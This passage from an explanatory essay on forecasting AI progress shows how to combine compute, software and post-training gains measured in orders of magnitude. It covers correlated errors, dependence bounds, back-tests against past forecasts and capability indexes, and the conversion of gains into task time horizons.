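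In simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

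Tadepalli's model includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the only constraint. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that after full automation the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years if no other bottleneck appeared. If experiments have a fixed weight of two thirds in research effort and their compute doesn't grow, only the remaining third of the return counts, or between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating.

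Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They too think productivity gains are still below the threshold but probably approaching it. A test by METR supports the view that current AI labour is a limited substitute for people. AI agents tasked with speeding up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

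### Separate trends or a joint model

A forecaster can extrapolate the terms separately if she expects compute, experiments, research staff and help from AI to keep growing roughly as they did during the years in her data. The trends in that data already reflect the links between drivers, so adding a further allowance for those links would count their effects twice. For example, if AI assistants contributed to the software gains of 2025 and 2026, a trend fitted to those years already includes that contribution.

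A forecaster needs a joint model for a pause, a shortage or automated research, because each breaks the pattern that produced her trends. A simple model is enough: she can choose a path for experiment compute and research labour, calculate software progress from it, and only then add the terms. For a pause, the total depends heavily on what is frozen. If the size of the largest run is frozen for four years but experiments keep growing as before, the total is 0 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 OOMs. If the freeze also covers experiments, the total falls to about 1.7 to 2.0 OOMs.

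Automated research needs its own scenario because a small change in the assumed strength of the feedback loop can determine whether progress fades or accelerates. Slightly raising the software term in the central forecast would hide this sensitivity.

She can then weight the scenarios by their probabilities. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to halved growth in compute and otherwise expects the past path to continue. With the plain sum, her mean forecast falls by 0.3 OOM, from 5.0 to 4.7. If she instead uses a total of 3.4 for the slow scenario, which is in the middle of the range with the lag, the mean falls by about 0.5, to 4.5.

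## Putting a range on the total when errors are correlated

The forecaster also needs a range around her total of 5.0 OOMs, and its width depends on whether her errors tend to go in the same direction. If compute, software and post-training all beat her forecast for the same reason, the errors add up, whereas errors with unrelated causes usually cancel in part. Correlation can more than double the chance of an extreme result without changing the mean of the total in OOMs.

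### The variance of a sum

Suppose the error in each term follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in OOMs. The standard deviation, σ, measures how spread out the errors are. About two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and 80% fall within 1.28. The variance is the standard deviation squared. For three terms,

variance of the total = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃

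The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 stand for compute, software and post-training. The correlation ρ₁₂ describes how the errors in compute and software move together. It is 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises. The product ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ is the covariance of the two errors, and it appears twice because squaring the sum of three errors produces each cross product twice.

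Suppose the standard deviations, also invented, are 0.5 for compute and 0.8 each for software and post-training. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is 0.25 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.53, so its standard deviation is 1.24. The 80% range is 5.0 ± 1.28 × 1.24, or 3.4 to 6.6.

If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the covariance terms add 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.64 = 1.44. The variance rises to 2.97 and the standard deviation to 1.72.

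| Correlation of every pair | Standard deviation | 80% range | Chance of 7 OOMs or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.90 | 3.8 to 6.2 | 1% |
| 0 | 1.24 | 3.4 to 6.6 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 3.1 to 6.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.8 to 7.2 | 12% |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.3 to 7.7 | 17% |

The last column matters most to someone who thinks a milestone needs a specific number of OOMs. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that people should spread their uncertainty about what human-level AI requires over OOMs of effective compute rather than years. On that view, a reader who believes a milestone needs 7 OOMs would give it a 5% or a 12% chance within four years, depending only on the correlation.

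Software and post-training contribute the largest covariance because both have large standard deviations. The forecaster should therefore think hardest about that pair, even if the link between compute and software is easier to explain.

### Adding the low ends and the high ends

A common shortcut is to add the low ends of the separate ranges, then the high ends. The 80% ranges here are 1.4 to 2.6 for compute, 1.0 to 3.0 for software and about 0 to 2.0 for post-training. Before rounding, their ends add up to 2.3 and 7.7, which is the bottom row of the table, so the shortcut assumes perfect correlation. If the errors are normal and uncorrelated, the range from 2.3 to 7.7 contains the total 97% of the time rather than 80%.

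Aschenbrenner's forecast fits this pattern. His low ends for compute and algorithms, 2 and 1, add up to 3, and his high ends, 3 and 3, add up to 6, which matches his range for the total. His range for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 also matches, since 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 and 4 + 2 = 6. He doesn't explain how he built either range or attach a probability to it, so the arithmetic suggests but doesn't prove that he used the shortcut.

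If his separate ranges for the future were symmetric 80% ranges with independent normal errors, the 80% range for the total would be about 3.4 to 5.6 OOMs. But he called 2 OOMs of compute "very likely" and 3 "plausible", which seems closer to a lower bound and an optimistic estimate than to the 10th and 90th percentiles. There are also good reasons to expect compute and algorithms to be positively correlated. His range may be reasonable, but a reader can't assign it a probability.

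Adding the low ends of the ranges together, and likewise the high ends, is correct when those ends are hard limits. If compute must add between 2 and 3 OOMs and algorithms between 1 and 3, the total must lie between 3 and 6 whatever the correlation. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, call the assumption behind this "nondependence", meaning that any value in one interval can occur with any value in the other. They distinguish it from independence, which is a claim about probabilities. Forecasters rarely have hard limits, and adding percentiles as if they were hard limits gives a misleading range.

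### The median total and the mean multiple

With normal errors, the median total is 5.0 OOMs at every correlation in the table, so the median multiple is always 100,000x. The mean multiple behaves very differently. If the total has mean μ and standard deviation σ in OOMs, then

mean multiple = 10^(μ + 1.15σ²)

where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. With no correlation, this is 10^(5.0 + 1.15 × 1.53), or about 10^6.8. With correlations of 0.5, it is about 10^8.4. The mean multiple has increased roughly 45-fold, although the forecaster hasn't changed her central estimate of any driver.

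The chance of a total at least as high as this mean is about 8% in the uncorrelated case (6.8 OOMs) and about 2% in the correlated case (8.4 OOMs). In the correlated case, half of the mean comes from totals above 11.8 OOMs, which have a probability of about 1 in 28,000. She can't know the shape of her error distribution that far out, and the normal curve ignores physical and financial limits that would rule out many of these outcomes. The mean multiple therefore depends mostly on the assumed curve. Capability also tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the median and the range in OOMs are more useful than the mean multiple.

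*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly a product of central estimates can mislead people who read it as a likely outcome. The paradox is that the universe has so many stars, yet we see no sign of other civilisations. Estimates of how many civilisations to expect usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. People typically enter a single number for each factor.

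A toy example from Sandberg and colleagues has nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Entering 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 × 10^(−44). When they instead drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The mean is still 100 civilisations, but the median is only about 9, because a few small factors are enough to make the product small.

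The gap is much wider in their version with realistic uncertainty. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The full distribution gives a 52% chance that the expected number is below one, so our failure to detect any is much less surprising than the mean alone would suggest.

Our forecaster avoids part of this problem by working in OOMs, where the central estimates add up to the median of the total if the errors are symmetric. But publishing 5.0 OOMs without a range would still hide the chance of a much smaller gain. With correlations of 0.5, there is a 12% chance that the total is below 3 OOMs, a gain of less than 1,000x.

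Sandberg and colleagues also explain that a normal distribution in OOMs is a natural choice when many independent factors are multiplied, because their product tends towards a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal. Their own seven factors were too few for this, because one very uncertain factor dominated the shape of the result. The running example has only three terms, so she uses a bell curve for convenience and should redraw it if one term has a lopsided or two-humped distribution.

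### Errors that persist from year to year

The variance formula also applies to the four years within a single term. Suppose the forecaster's estimate of yearly software progress has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOMs. If the errors are independent from year to year, the variances add to 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, and the standard deviation over four years is 0.6 OOMs. If she has misjudged the underlying growth rate, the same error recurs every year, and the standard deviation is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 OOMs.

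The gap grows with the length of the forecast. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of years when each year's error is independent, but in proportion to the number of years when the error comes from misjudging a constant rate. Over eight years, it would be 0.85 OOMs in the first case and 2.4 OOMs in the second.

Most forecasts contain both kinds of error. Suppose a forecaster is uncertain about the growth rate by 0.2 OOM a year and also expects independent yearly variation of 0.2 OOM. The four-year variance is (4 × 0.2)² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80, for a standard deviation of 0.89 OOM. Uncertainty about the rate accounts for 80% of that variance, so improving the estimate of the rate would narrow the range far more than predicting which years will be unusually good.

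The scatter of individual years around a historical trend line is mainly evidence about errors that change from year to year. To estimate the errors that persist, a forecaster can look at how much studies disagree about the line's slope. A range based only on the scatter will be too narrow because it mostly leaves out the persistent errors.

Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress is 2x to 50x a year. The interval describes uncertainty about a single rate. If that rate stays constant and its logarithm has normal errors, the standard deviation of the four-year total is about 2.2 OOMs. Treating each year as an independent draw from the same interval would give only 1.1 OOMs.

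The estimate also covers post-training, so it should be compared with the sum of her two terms. The standard deviation of that sum is 1.1 with no correlation and 1.6 with perfect correlation, both well below 2.2. Better evidence about the rate could justify her narrower errors. Without it, the 0.8s are too small, and no choice of correlation will fully correct for that.

### Choosing the correlations

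The safest first step is to name causes that would move two terms at once. Lower investment, for example, would reduce both training runs and the experiments that improve software. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) note in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that, in engineering, failures with a common cause can often dominate random hardware failures. An analyst who multiplies the separate failure probabilities misses the common-cause failures.

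When two errors share a cause, their covariance can be calculated from the cause's effect on each. Suppose a one-standard-deviation surprise in investment moves compute by 0.4 OOM and software by 0.5 OOM, and the rest of each error is unrelated. The covariance is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Dividing by the product of the two errors' full standard deviations, 0.5 and 0.8, gives a correlation of 0.20/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5. A second, unrelated cause would add its own covariance, which could be negative.

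She can also estimate the correlation by asking how many OOMs she would expect from software if compute came in one standard deviation high, at 2.5 OOMs. If the errors are normal, her answer should be 2.0 + 0.8ρ, where ρ is the correlation. An answer of 2.4 implies a correlation of 0.5, and an answer of 2.0 implies zero, even if she says the errors share causes.

The model in which research runs on compute gives a rough check on the correlation. In its halved-growth scenario, losing 1.0 OOM of compute lowered software by about 0.55 to 0.72 OOM. Multiplying that response by the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.5/0.8, gives a correlation of 0.34 to 0.45. This assumes that surprises in training compute come with equal surprises in experiment compute, and that software responds at the same rate to small surprises as to large ones. If her joint model already makes software depend on compute,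 including this part of the correlation would count the link twice.

Help from AI systems probably drives progress in both software and post-training. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put its forecast for the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because the group expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. A forecaster who misjudges this speedup will probably be wrong about both terms in the same direction.

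A shortage of training text is harder to classify. Aschenbrenner calls it a potentially important source of variance in either direction. Developers might fail to find a way around it and get little improvement from additional compute. Or they might learn to train on much better data and gain more than the old trend predicted. The first outcome would probably reduce growth in both compute and software, because developers would have less reason to pay for larger runs. The second would raise software, but its effect on compute depends on whether developers spend the savings on bigger models.

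Some correlations should be negative, because when software is estimated as the residual, overestimating past compute growth means underestimating software by the same amount. Suppose all of the compute error carries over in this way, and the remaining software error is unrelated to it. The covariance is then −0.25 and the correlation is −0.25/(0.5 × 0.8) = −0.63. If post-training has no correlation with either, the standard deviation of the total falls to 1.01 and the 80% range narrows to 3.7–6.3.

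That extreme is unlikely, because much of the uncertainty about compute is about future spending, and errors in the historical records won't offset it. Errors in the software and post-training terms can also be negatively correlated. If she knows their joint gain fairly well but not how to divide it, raising her estimate of one should lower her estimate of the other.

For compute and software, a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.5 seems reasonable if most of the uncertainty is about future investment, and a value near or below zero if most of it is about how to divide past progress between the two. The evidence doesn't support much more precision. Running the calculation at −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would show whether the choice matters. In the running example, going from the lowest value to the highest raises the chance of 7 OOMs or more from 1% to 12%, but the 80% range includes 4 to 6 at all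 four values.

Not every set of three correlations is possible. They must satisfy

1 + 2ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ρ₂₃ − ρ₁₂² − ρ₁₃² − ρ₂₃² ≥ 0

and each must lie between −1 and 1. She couldn't, for example, give compute and software a correlation of −0.8 and make post-training correlate at 0.6 with both, because the left side would be −0.94. Ferson and colleagues report that early versions of @Risk, a commercial simulation program, didn't check this condition and would have produced nonsensical results from impossible correlations.

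### Correlation inside a simulation

Forecasters who don't want to assume normal errors can run a simulation that draws a value for each input, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. Drawing the inputs separately treats them as independent, even if the model's equations later link the quantities they describe.

Drawing inputs independently can distort the range when historical data constrain a combination of inputs better than the individual inputs. In the research model, software grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. Suppose both have grown by 0.5 OOM a year, so the data support a ratio of 1, but λ and β could each be 0.5 or 1. A simulation that draws the two exponents separately, with equal probability for each value, will give them different values in half of its runs. At the historical rate of compute growth, those runs have software growing at 0.25 or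 1.0 OOM a year, which contradicts the observed 0.5. The forecaster should draw the ratio and one exponent, then calculate the other.

Combining estimates from different studies can cause the same problem. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the research community's uncertainty by randomly drawing a published value for each factor in the Drake equation and multiplying the results. This separates values that a researcher chose together. Doing the same for AI progress could pair a software estimate with a post-training estimate that overlaps it. A simulation should keep estimates together when their definitions depend on each other.

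The main simulation by Sandberg and colleagues also treats the factors as uncorrelated. Other researchers had shown that enough correlation could affect a related argument about where the obstacles to advanced civilisations lie. Sandberg and colleagues therefore tested two physical causes of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found that the effect was modest. An AI forecaster could similarly test an investment slump or a chip shortage as a cause of correlation. This would be more informative than adding an arbitrary correlation to every pair of drivers.

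Even with the right correlations, a simulation also requires a copula, a function that specifies how the separate distributions fit together. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, use one to join two differently shaped distributions at several levels of correlation without changing either shape. A copula would therefore allow the post-training term to have a distribution that stops at zero. This would be more realistic than a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives an 11% chance of a negative gain, because developers could avoid most such losses by keeping today's methods.

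A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee independence either. Ferson and colleagues consider two whole numbers, each equally likely to take any value from 1 to 25. If the numbers are independent, the chance that their sum is below 14 is about 12%. If they are uncorrelated but dependent, the chance can be anything from zero to about 40%.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If the forecaster knows the separate distributions but has no idea how the errors are related, she can still limit the chance of a high total. Let X and Y be two terms, and split a threshold z into any two parts, x and y. The total can reach z only if X reaches x or Y reaches y. Therefore

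chance of z or more ≤ chance that X ≥ x + chance that Y ≥ y

She can try every split and keep the smallest result. The same argument works for low totals. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked for the best possible bounds of this kind, and G. D. Makarov found them for two terms in 1981. *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum* (Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer, 1987) showed that these bounds follow from a simple inequality and extended them to other operations, including multiplying positive quantities.

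Other forms of dependence can make a high total more likely than perfect correlation does. Suppose each of two terms has an 80% chance of adding 1 OOM, a 10% chance of adding 2 and a 10% chance of adding 3. The chance that the total is at least 5 is 3% if the terms are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated, and so always equal. But if a 2 in one term always comes with a 3 in the other, the chance is 20%, the highest possible given each term's probabilities.

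For software and post-training in the running example, whose means add up to 3.0, the results are:

| What she assumes about the errors | 10th percentile of the total | 90th percentile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.55 | 4.45 |
| Jointly normal, correlation 0.5 | 1.22 | 4.78 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.95 | 5.05 |
| Positive dependence of any form | no lower than 0.39 | no higher than 5.61 |
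| Nothing | no lower than 0.37 | no higher than 5.63 |

"Positive dependence" means that low values of the two terms occur together, and high values occur together, at least as often as they would if the terms were independent. Knowing this hardly narrows the bounds. A correlation of 0.5 gives a much narrower range only because the second row also assumes that the errors are jointly normal.

Dependence can also change the median, which is 3.0 in the first three rows but could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.1 if we assume nothing about dependence. Ferson and colleagues warn that varying the correlation, even from −1 to 1, misses this uncertainty. In their example, most of the missed uncertainty is in the middle of the distribution, not in the extreme tails.

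By the same kind of argument, the 10th percentile of the total for all three terms is at least 1.2 OOMs and the 90th is at most 8.8. The chance of 7 OOMs or more is at most about 50%. These limits are valid, but tighter ones may exist for three terms. Kreinovich and Ferson, in *Computing Best-Possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum of Several Variables*, prove that finding the tightest limits is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case as the number of terms grows.

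Ferson and colleagues advise analysts to start with no assumption about dependence and narrow the range only as evidence allows. That makes sense for a pressure tank, where underestimating a rare failure could be fatal. For a central forecast of AI progress, a range of 1.2 to 8.8 OOMs is too wide to be very useful, and its ends require patterns of error that the forecaster may have no reason to expect. A range with stated correlations is more informative for most readers. The forecaster should add the bounds if a decision depends on an unlikely total, for example when judging whether a safety plan would still work after 7 OOMs. She can also combine the two approaches by assuming independence for pairs where she has good evidence of it and assuming nothing about the dependence between the others.

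## Checking the total against observed progress

A forecaster can test her method on past years and compare her total with a direct extrapolation of measured capability. Both tests are less strict than they look, because researchers can't observe effective compute directly. They have to infer it from training compute and benchmark scores, which they can measure.

### Rerunning the sum on past years

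Aschenbrenner puts the long-run trends in compute and algorithms at 0.5 OOM a year each. A forecaster who applied those rates in 2019 would have expected 2.0 OOMs from each over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 4.0 in total. Situational Awareness gives Epoch AI estimates of 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Compute therefore grew by 3.3 to 4.0 OOMs, at least 1.3 more than the 2.0 forecast for compute. About 1.9 OOMs of that growth came in a single year, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which Aschenbrenner explains as a one-off jump from a small experiment to an entire data centre.

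Her algorithms term would have been too high, if anything. Aschenbrenner attributes only 1 to 2 OOMs over the period to algorithms, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI says it finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. This error partly offsets the one in her compute term, so her total of 4.0 would have been fairly close to his later estimate of 4.5 to 6. Because a total can be nearly right by luck, a back-test should report the error in each term. This back-test is a real test only of the compute term, because Aschenbrenner got his algorithms figure largely by adjusting the same trend of 0.5 OOMs a year that the test is supposed to examine.

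### Scoring the forecast for 2023 to 2027

Aschenbrenner's forecast for the years after GPT-4 runs to the end of 2027, so any score is provisional.

| Term | Forecast | Evidence by October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible | About 1.4 for the largest runs by 2025, 0.5 to 0.8 for GPT-5 | Roughly on course; no good data for 2026 |
| Algorithmic efficiencies | 1 to 3 OOMs | 1.6 to 2.8 if published trends held | Can't be scored |
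| Unhobbling | No number | Reasoning models arrived in 2024 | Right direction, but no OOMs to score |

The compute entry uses three models in the Rosetta Stone data whose training compute Epoch AI puts between about 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The midpoint of that range is 1.4 OOMs above the midpoint of the range for GPT-4, and the extremes give 0.9 to 1.9. By mid-2025 the forecast period was about half over, so the largest runs were ahead of a steady path to 2 OOMs. GPT-5, the leading model, was slightly behind that path. It used around a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which is 0.5 to 0.8 OOM more than GPT-4 if Grok 4 was one of the three.

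Compute data for recent closed models are scarce after that, as the institute notes in comments on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. If compute has stayed flat since mid-2025, which would fit the slow growth described in its newsletter, the largest run needs another 0.6 OOM by the end of 2027 to reach Aschenbrenner's 2 OOMs, and the leading model needs about 1.3.

The algorithms term can't be scored because the result depends on the choice of estimate. Over the 3.6 years since GPT-4's release, the 2024 trend for language models gives 1.6 OOMs and the Rosetta Stone trend gives 2.8, both inside his range. But small controlled experiments on recipes and data showed only about 0.2 OOM a year, which would put the total at the end of 2027 just below his lower limit of 1.

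On unhobbling, he wrote that models mostly answered without reasoning first, and that a little reinforcement learning might let them use far more computation on each problem. OpenAI released its first reasoning models later that year. He anticipated the kind of progress well, but he gave no total that anyone could check.

### Extrapolating the total directly

The alternative is to ignore the drivers and extend a line through measured capability. Epoch AI maintains an index for this purpose, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then chooses the values that best reproduce the known results:

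expected benchmark score = S-curve of α × (C − D)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have been run on some of the same benchmarks, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if those two have none in common. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* divides the data by date instead and gets about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Both analyses show a large acceleration, though the earlier scores are uncertain.

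Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration with a method forecasters could copy. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated this. On three of four capability measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate. Those three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. The fourth, which limits models to five attempts at writing working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data.

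Direct extrapolation can also miss badly. Extending a trend of 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have predicted about 146 two years later, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Nobody could have fitted a trend to reasoning models before any existed, but a forecaster who listed possible drivers, as Aschenbrenner did, could at least have included longer reasoning.

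### What one OOM is worth in index points

To compare the index with a sum, the forecaster needs to convert between points and OOMs. One way is to use the Rosetta Stone paper, which applies the same method on a different scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 index points, so one unit is about 24 points. Ho and colleagues found that an OOM of compute adds 0.387 units on average, or 9.2 points.

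Points per OOM can also be estimated from the current scores of models that share a recipe. Llama 2-70B has ten times the parameters of Llama 2-7B and was trained on the same amount of text, so it took ten times the compute. It scores 113.6 and the smaller model 98.4, a gain of 15 points for one OOM. Llama 3.1-405B took about 50 times the compute of Llama 3.1-8B and scores 13.6 points more, or 8 points per OOM. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points per natural-log unit equals 15 points per OOM, the same as the Llama 2 result.

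| Exchange rate | 14 points a year in OOMs | Over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points per OOM (Llama 3.1) | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| 9.2 points per OOM (Rosetta Stone average) | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 15 points per OOM (Llama 2; Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.9 | 3.7 |

The total of 5.0 in the running example falls within this range, so the index gives no reason to reject it. This is weak evidence for the total, because 4 and 7 would also fall within the range. The Llama models score below 130, and the exchange rate may differ for models that score above 160.

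The same rates allow a rough check on Aschenbrenner's total. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the best score rose by 36 points in 3.2 years, equivalent to between 2.4 and 4.5 OOMs. Steady progress toward his best guess of 5 OOMs would have reached about 3.4 by then. The index measures finished models, so this estimate includes the unhobbling that he left out of his total, and compute and algorithms alone have probably added less.

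### Why a fitted software term can't confirm itself

Suppose the forecaster adds the Rosetta Stone figure for software, 0.77 OOM a year, to 0.65 for compute and finds that the total, 1.42, exactly matches the observed rise in capability. The match is no evidence that the total is right, because Ho and colleagues calculated software progress by subtracting compute growth from the observed rise. The sum would match even if they had the wrong slope or growth rate.

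Switching to another index helps only a little. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a different set of benchmark scores, but it covers many of the same models and its compute figures are equally uncertain. If developers have tuned those models to do well on benchmarks, both indexes will overstate progress.

An independent check needs a software term estimated from other data, such as experiments that train old and new methods with the same compute, because a term fitted to the observed progress can't fail the check. The September 2026 experiment on recipes and data found a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or 0.20 OOM. Adding 0.6 for compute gives 0.8 OOM a year, which predicts a rise of 6 to 12 index points a year. That range includes the 6 points a year gained by models without reasoning training but falls short of the 14 points a year since reasoning training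 was introduced. Post-training could explain the difference, and so could gains that appear only in training runs above the experiment's limit of 10^19 FLOP.

The forecaster can also check her total independently against future models. She can publish her terms now, wait for a developer to disclose the compute behind a new model, and compare the model's score with her prediction. Benchmarks created after the forecast are best for this, because neither her estimates nor the developers' training could have drawn on them.

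A forecaster can also apply a yearly rate to two particular models and ask what could explain the implied gain in efficiency. Epoch AI does this in its newsletter with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. At its best guess of 10x a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient between them, which Epoch AI calls crazy for two models with fairly similar designs. Better data and gains that grow with scale might explain it, but Epoch AI isn't convinced they account for the full amount, which is a reason to be cautious about using 10x a year.

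### When splitting a quantity into factors helps

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied a simpler version of this choice, in which people estimate an unfamiliar quantity either directly or by estimating its factors and multiplying them. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people between the two methods and asked them questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. Splitting the problem improved the estimates, especially when people knew little about the subject.

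MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the benefit was less general. They expected splitting to help only with very large and uncertain quantities, and began by reanalysing two earlier studies. They measured error as the ratio between the estimate and the truth, so an error of 3x means the estimate was three times too high or too low.

| Problems | Typical error, estimated whole | Typical error, split |
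|---|---|---|
| Six large and uncertain quantities (1988 study) | 99x | 3.0x |
| Three large and uncertain quantities (1975 study) | 18x | 5.7x |
| Five smaller quantities that people agreed on (1988 study) | 1.8x | 2.3x |

They then ran an experiment with 280 people and ten problems. Splitting cut the typical error from 93x to 1.9x for the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, but raised it from 4.9x to 47x for yearly immigration from Argentina, a much smaller number. They report a typical improvement of roughly 20-fold on the six large quantities, but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about 3.4x, or 0.5 OOM. On the four small quantities, splitting made the median error about 1.4 times larger. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, count 17 such comparisons and report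 an average error reduction of 35% across the nine with usable figures.

Errors in multiplied factors tend to cancel when they are unrelated and compound when they are shared. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20% too high and the other 17% too low, the product is almost exactly right. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer, and their errors were not independent, so splitting the question gave them more ways to go wrong. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplying factors is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

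MacGregor and Armstrong advise estimating the whole directly if such estimates vary less than estimates built from the parts. Our forecaster's 100,000x is large and uncertain, but only compute is clearly easier to estimate than the total, and published estimates of software progress vary enormously. Their advice therefore favours extending the index directly if she expects recent trends to continue. Splitting is more useful when one driver is about to change, because a line through past scores can't show what a halt in compute growth would do. These experiments are only a loose guide, though, because the participants answered from memory and the alternative to splitting was an unaided guess rather than a trend line fitted to data.

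### From OOMs to abilities

Even a correct total leaves open what the new model can do. Ho and colleagues tried to make their capability score more concrete by relating it to METR's time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

The relation explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. One OOM of compute adds 0.387 to the score, so it should multiply the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.387), or about 4.2.

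Five OOMs would then multiply the horizon by about 1,300. But the slopes from the separate LLaMA families give multipliers from 160 to 4,700, so a model five OOMs beyond GPT-5 might manage tasks that take a person anywhere from three months to seven years of full-time work. The spread disappears if the forecaster got her OOMs from an index trend using the same slope, but then she could have extrapolated the score directly, without using OOMs.

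A single score also hides differences between models. Claude models do better than their overall scores predict on a software engineering test and worse on one that involves images. Two models with equal effective compute could differ in the same way.

Redwood Research suggests that once AI systems match the best human experts, an extra OOM could provide three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among professionals. For example, a system comparable to the 1,000th best software engineer would become comparable to the 50th best. A developer could instead choose fewer copies and more intelligence, or the reverse.

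Redwood Research prefers another version, in which each OOM adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. The two versions give similar results near the top of the human range but diverge beyond it. Suppose a system equals the best person in a profession of 2 million and then gains five OOMs. On the ranking version, it would be as good as the best person from about 3 million Earths. On the preferred version, it would gain 6 standard deviations, and if ability followed a bell curve that far out, finding its equal would take more than 10^21 Earths. Human ability has limits well short of that, so the comparison shows only that the same number of OOMs can imply very different levels of ability.

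The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations per OOM is thin, as Redwood Research acknowledges. GPT-4 did about 1 standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, but the gain ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. Each successive OpenAI reasoning model also improved by about 1 standard deviation in programming contests. Comparisons between brain size and IQ suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. At those rates, five OOMs could produce a gain of 5 to 30 standard deviations.

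The value of extra ability also varies by field. The best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than typical ones, which suggests that greater ability would keep improving results there for a while. In other fields, the benefits may shrink soon after ability passes the human maximum. A forecaster interested in a particular task should therefore look for a trend on that task, and use the OOMs mainly to judge whether the causes of the trend are likely to continue.
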